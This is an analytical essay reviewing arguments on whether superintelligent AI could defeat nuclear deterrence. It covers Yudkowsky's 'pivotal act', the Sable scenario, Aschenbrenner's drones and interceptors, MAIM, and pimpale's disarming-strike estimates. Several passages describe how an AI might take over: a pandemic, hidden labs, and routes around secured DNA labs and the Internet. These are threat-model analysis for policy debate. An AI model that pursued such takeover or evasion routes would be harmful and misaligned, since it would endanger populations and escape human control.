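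Yudkowsky thinks that even a well-intentioned AI project would need something nearly as powerful. He expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so the first would have to stop them with what he calls a "pivotal act." His usual example is using nanomachines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation.

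It might be an underestimate. Many of the chips are in the United States and China, and a government whose data centers burned would still have its nuclear weapons. If it could identify the attacker, the project's home country would be in danger. The project would have to hide its part in the attack, persuade the nuclear powers not to respond, or also disarm them.

*AGI Ruin* also stresses that people will have to make a dangerous AI safe on the first critical try. Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. Similarly, an AI planning to attack nuclear powers could not fail many times without people noticing.

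He does think a superintelligence could learn from far less evidence than people need. At best, one bit of information rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could pick out the right answer from about a million. That is a good reason to expect it to need fewer experiments. But the AI would still have to get the right 20 bits, and it could not tell where a submarine is now just from information about where it was yesterday.

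In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that includes a story about an AI called Sable. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* says the story "isn't a prediction" and warns readers not to get too attached to one version of events.

Biology plays an important part in the Sable scenario. AI in Context made a 40-minute video based on it, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions that the book has a global pandemic in several waves. An AI that used a disease would not need molecular manufacturing at the start. A pandemic might also leave governments with no obvious enemy to retaliate against, but it would not disable their missiles.

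Another page on the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, considers what would happen if governments secured the Internet and the laboratories that make DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would make no difference in the long run, because a superintelligence would find another way. It might found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory.

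Yudkowsky had answered earlier doubts in the same way. The reply is plausible, but both alternatives could take much longer than placing an order by email, and neither is a method a critic could test against a nuclear arsenal.

### Sensors, drones and interceptors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the assumption to nuclear weapons most confidently. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent." He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. A country a couple of years ahead, he thought, could then destroy a rival's military power without suffering significant casualties.

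Most of the devices he described are close relatives of the ones Gubrud had imagined in 1997.

| Way of defeating retaliation | Gubrud, 1997 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the submarines | Miniature sensors throughout the oceans | Better sensor networks and better analysis of their data |
| Disable weapons before launch | Devices the size of tiny insects | Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones |
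| Intercept the missiles | Mass-produced interceptors, against a limited attack | Thousands of interceptors for each missile |
| Kill the leaders | Not among his four methods | Small drones that threaten every leader and official |
| Survive the explosions | Deep shelters for the whole population | Not among his methods |
| Make the equipment | Self-copying assemblers | Robot factories that multiply rapidly |

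The biggest change is in the last row. Robot factories would probably multiply much more slowly than assemblers, but they would not depend on a new kind of chemistry. This makes Aschenbrenner's version easier to believe, though a mouse-sized drone that can cross a continent unseen is also far beyond current technology. The smallest military drones now in use fly for about half an hour.

Gubrud expected rivals to keep up and doubted that anyone would get the chance to use such an advantage, whereas Aschenbrenner thought it would be "no contest" between a country with superintelligence and one without it.

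Aschenbrenner supported this mainly by analogy. He estimated that the United States and its allies were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had been able to prepare its defenses, yet it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

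These figures are good evidence that a lead of a few decades can be enough to defeat a large conventional army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Gubrud had cited the same war as the kind of experience that makes planners overconfident. The coalition also did badly at the part of the war most like a disarming strike. Its aircraft spent weeks hunting for the trucks that carried Iraq's Scud missiles, and the U.S. Air Force could not later confirm that they had destroyed any.

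His other example was Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 projectiles, many of which were slow drones rather than missiles. If a defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 300 nuclear warheads, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 5 percent. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy also cautioned against drawing conclusions from Israel's Iron Dome, because it protects small areas from small rockets. Defending the whole United States against intercontinental missiles is far harder.

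Aschenbrenner gave two accounts of how quickly a lead could become decisive, and they depend on different weapons. In the first, a country uses a lead of a few years to build millions of interceptors and billions of drones. In the second, a lead of only months is enough because the first superintelligences can shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with smaller drone swarms or design biological weapons. The second account leaves little time to build factories, so it depends much more on hacking. Hacking would be difficult against air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

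He also appealed to an unknown invention, suggesting that AI might find entirely new methods, such as "remotely deactivating all the nukes." He acknowledged that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical difficulties would slow things down, but he did not think his conclusion required anything so extraordinary.

Two other parts of the essay make the conclusion less certain. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to steal American AI secrets unless security improved greatly, which could eliminate the lead. He also imagined that new technology might make nuclear arsenals many times larger and allow undetected delivery, in which case AI could strengthen retaliation as well as undermine it.

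### From forecast to premise

*Situational Awareness* had readers well beyond the AI safety community. pimpale notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it, and thinks it did much to make decisive strategic advantage a background assumption in writing on AI policy.

Half a year later, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) examined the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence first. They pointed out that the argument for racing requires superintelligence to produce a very fast or sudden jump in military ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence, they wrote, because the leader's advantage would not be decisive if a nuclear power could still credibly threaten to retaliate. Bostrom's definition had implied this second requirement, but he never stated it so clearly.

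Katzke and Futerman cited Aschenbrenner for the requirement and said they were assuming, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would meet it. They wanted to show that a race would be a mistake even if its supporters were right. If China or Russia believed that an American project would make their arsenals useless, they would have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeded. They might use conventional missiles or cyberattacks and hope to keep the war limited.

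In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy around a similar danger. As Delaney explains, they expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to develop superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM. It resembles mutually assured destruction, except that countries threaten each other's AI projects rather than cities.

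The three men softened the novel-weapon assumption but kept it. They mentioned several possible "superweapons" that could put nuclear deterrence in doubt, but recognized that defeating deterrence would be very difficult. Their strategy depends on governments taking the possibility seriously enough to act, not on the weapons working. A list of plausible technologies therefore supports the strategy better than it would support a prediction that one country would win.

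Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70 percent |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60 percent |
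| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent |

Together these estimates give about a 25 percent chance. The first estimate is about what China would believe, not whether superintelligence would actually defeat its nuclear weapons. The only general reason Delaney gives for doubting the first claim is that defeating those weapons would be difficult. Delaney notes that tiny drones would miss some weapons and that governments can keep nuclear command systems air-gapped.

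Delaney also distinguishes two kinds of advantage that Bostrom's definition combined. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly achieve its aims against any opponent but might suffer great harm in the process, while one with an "overwhelming" advantage could achieve them with very little harm to itself. If China kept some of its nuclear weapons, the United States might have a decisive advantage and still decide not to use it.

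Nuclear weapons could also affect the outcome before anyone had built a superweapon. Delaney considers what would happen if China exploded a few warheads high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electricity grids and computers across a wide area and might set American AI back by years. The United States probably could not intercept every warhead in time. A country in the lead would therefore need to protect its AI industry from existing nuclear weapons while it developed new weapons to defeat them. China would be taking an enormous risk, since the United States could retaliate.

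### A disarming strike, one route at a time

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2026), pimpale tries to work out how a country would carry out a disarming strike. The analysis begins with the argument that early superintelligence would probably develop technologies people already know about before it found anything entirely new, because the known ones would be easier. A country that feared its rivals might catch up would also have reason to use the first method that worked.

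The essay's historical example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells knew that radioactive materials contained enormous energy and reasoned that releasing it quickly would make a terrible weapon, though he did not know how to do so. One successful prediction is weak evidence that people can generally foresee new weapons. But the approach does let readers check the estimates for satellites and missiles. pimpale leaves nanotechnology and unknown inventions to the end of the list.

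*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* takes up the first item on that list. It assumes that AI can do most programming and routine office work, and that the United States or China has a clear lead. pimpale thinks the attack would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most missiles, bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases. The attacker would then have to find the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the victim could fire, both of which would be difficult.

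Existing weapons could do much of the second task. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. In their scenario, a surprise American attack would have had to hit 799 points in Russia with 2,890 warheads, nearly twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty later allowed each country. More accurate missiles would reduce the number of warheads needed, and pimpale thinks they would also permit much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to consider such an attack.

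Finding the submarines is harder, and *how recently* the attacker has seen them matters a great deal. Suppose a submarine moves at 10 kilometers per hour in an unknown direction, and a nuclear explosion destroys any submarine within 5 kilometers. If *t* is the number of hours since the last sighting, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10*t* kilometers. The attacker would need at least

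(10*t*/5)² = 4*t*²

warheads to cover that circle. This comes to 4 warheads after one hour and 144 after six. After 12 hours it is 576, which is almost the whole Chinese arsenal of about 600. After a day it is more than 2,300, for a single submarine.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a similar point without these figures. An attacker with a large technological lead could perhaps find hidden weapons, but would still have to destroy them all at once with a limited number of warheads. This would be especially difficult with an arsenal as small as China's. The author therefore doubts that attacking the weapons would be enough by itself. Killing leaders and cutting communications might delay the order to retaliate by minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

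Both writers expect some weapons to survive, so both turn to missile defense. pimpale says that missile defense makes the plan viable and suggests about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, supported by thousands on the ground. Starlink, the largest satellite network, had roughly a tenth as many satellites at the end of 2025. If each interceptor in orbit lasted five years, the country would have to replace 20,000 a year.

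An interceptor in orbit tries to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and at any moment most of the interceptors are too far away to reach the missile in time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Spread evenly over the Earth, 1,600 interceptors would each have to cover about 320,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Poland.

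If the number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from the same place. They could stop more if the launches were far apart, because different interceptors would be in range, but fewer if the missiles had faster-burning engines, as many Russian and American missiles do.

So pimpale's network might stop the missiles from one submarine that the first strike had missed, but it could not stop the missiles from several hundred intact silos firing at once. pimpale does not claim that it could, since he expects the first strike to have destroyed the silos. The missile defense therefore depends on the first strike, and the first strike depends on surprise, which would be hard to achieve while building 100,000 satellites.

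An attacker might try to hide what it was building. pimpale imagines a country violating the Outer Space Treaty by putting nuclear weapons in orbit and pretending they are data centers. If its rival discovered them, the country would lose the advantage of surprise and might provoke the war it was planning to win.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that missile defense would not stop a weapon that never had to travel. A desperate country could build a huge nuclear bomb designed to spread long-lasting radioactive material and explode it on its own territory, or it could prepare an uncontrollable disease. These weapons would also kill its own people, so the threat to use them might not be believable before an attack, but an attacker about to destroy the country might still have to take it seriously.

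Neither essay reports an experiment. pimpale calls the analysis qualitative because so much of the necessary information is secret, but supports it with the history of warning systems and published studies of existing weapons. The estimates of speed and warning time are therefore better supported than the estimate that AI could make 100,000 interceptors affordable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* relies on similar engineering arguments about missiles and submarines, and on broader judgments about politics and economic growth.

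### Different targets

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers whether the United States could use a large lead in AI against three kinds of nuclear power. China is the hardest case, although it has fewer warheads than Russia, because it can develop its own AI. It could use AI to design better ways to hide its weapons, automate its factories and give its leaders reliable advice. The author thinks the United States would probably never be certain enough to attack. That uncertainty would give China more time to improve its forces, which would make the United States even less certain.

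Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in advanced AI. The author does not expect the United States to disarm Russia in a sudden strike, but thinks the American and Chinese economies might grow so fast that Russia becomes unimportant and eventually collapses politically, as the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet example does not fully support this, because economic failure does not disarm a country. Russia kept its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they still protect it from attack. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet this has not given the United States great influence over what Russia cares about most. A much larger economic gap might have a stronger effect.

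The author thinks the remaining nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, since they have fewer weapons and mostly depend more on other countries. That seems right if one of them faces the attacker alone. But pimpale notes that Britain and France belong to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. China could not safely assume it would have to defeat only one arsenal at a time.

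pimpale and the author of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* disagree less than their titles suggest. The first asks whether a disarming strike could become technically possible and assumes a significant lead. The second asks whether the United States is likely to get such a lead over particular countries. A strike against China could be possible in principle and still very unlikely because China has a strong AI industry.

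### Whether a fast lead could outrun countermeasures

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also made their case in *Foreign Affairs*, think deterrence will probably survive, mainly because an attacker would need near-certainty and the defender's countermeasures are often cheap. They add that some protections have little to do with information. An AI might find a command bunker 700 meters underground, but a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon might still not destroy it. The defender can also tamper with what an attacker's AI learns, for example by changing how decoys behave during missile tests that it knows the attacker is watching.

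They support this with studies of particular weapons. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who examined how navies might use AI to hunt submarines and how submarines might respond, and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. His forecast is more specific than a general appeal to human ingenuity, but it may not hold if AI compresses many decades of research into a few years.

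Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could turn into military advantage faster than other states could adapt, which would leave those states' arsenals vulnerable at times. Lalwani says a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus." pimpale goes further and expects the country with better AI to stay ahead of countermeasures.

A simple model helps to show what this would require. Suppose the attacker takes *a* months to overcome each countermeasure and the defender takes *d* months to produce the next one. If each side waits for the other's move, the defender is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

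*d* / (*a* + *d*).

If the defender takes two years to respond and the attacker takes six months, the defender is vulnerable 80 percent of the time. If the defender needs only a month to put up nets or build decoys, the figure falls to about 14 percent. AI could shorten the attacker's response time, but it would help less if the attacker needed new satellites than if it needed a new computer program. The attacker would also have to know when the defender was vulnerable.

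Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous advances might be the ones nobody could see. A country might suddenly get much better at interpreting the satellite images and signals it already collected, and its rivals would see no reason to move their weapons. They would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile defense. According to pimpale, an attacker needs both better tracking and a large missile defense, so it could hide some of its preparations but probably not all.

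Winter-Levy expects governments and armed forces to change more slowly than the technology, even in a fast takeoff. They would have to test new systems, revise their plans and decide whether they were willing to start a nuclear war. A state controlled by its usual leaders would find it hard to skip these steps.
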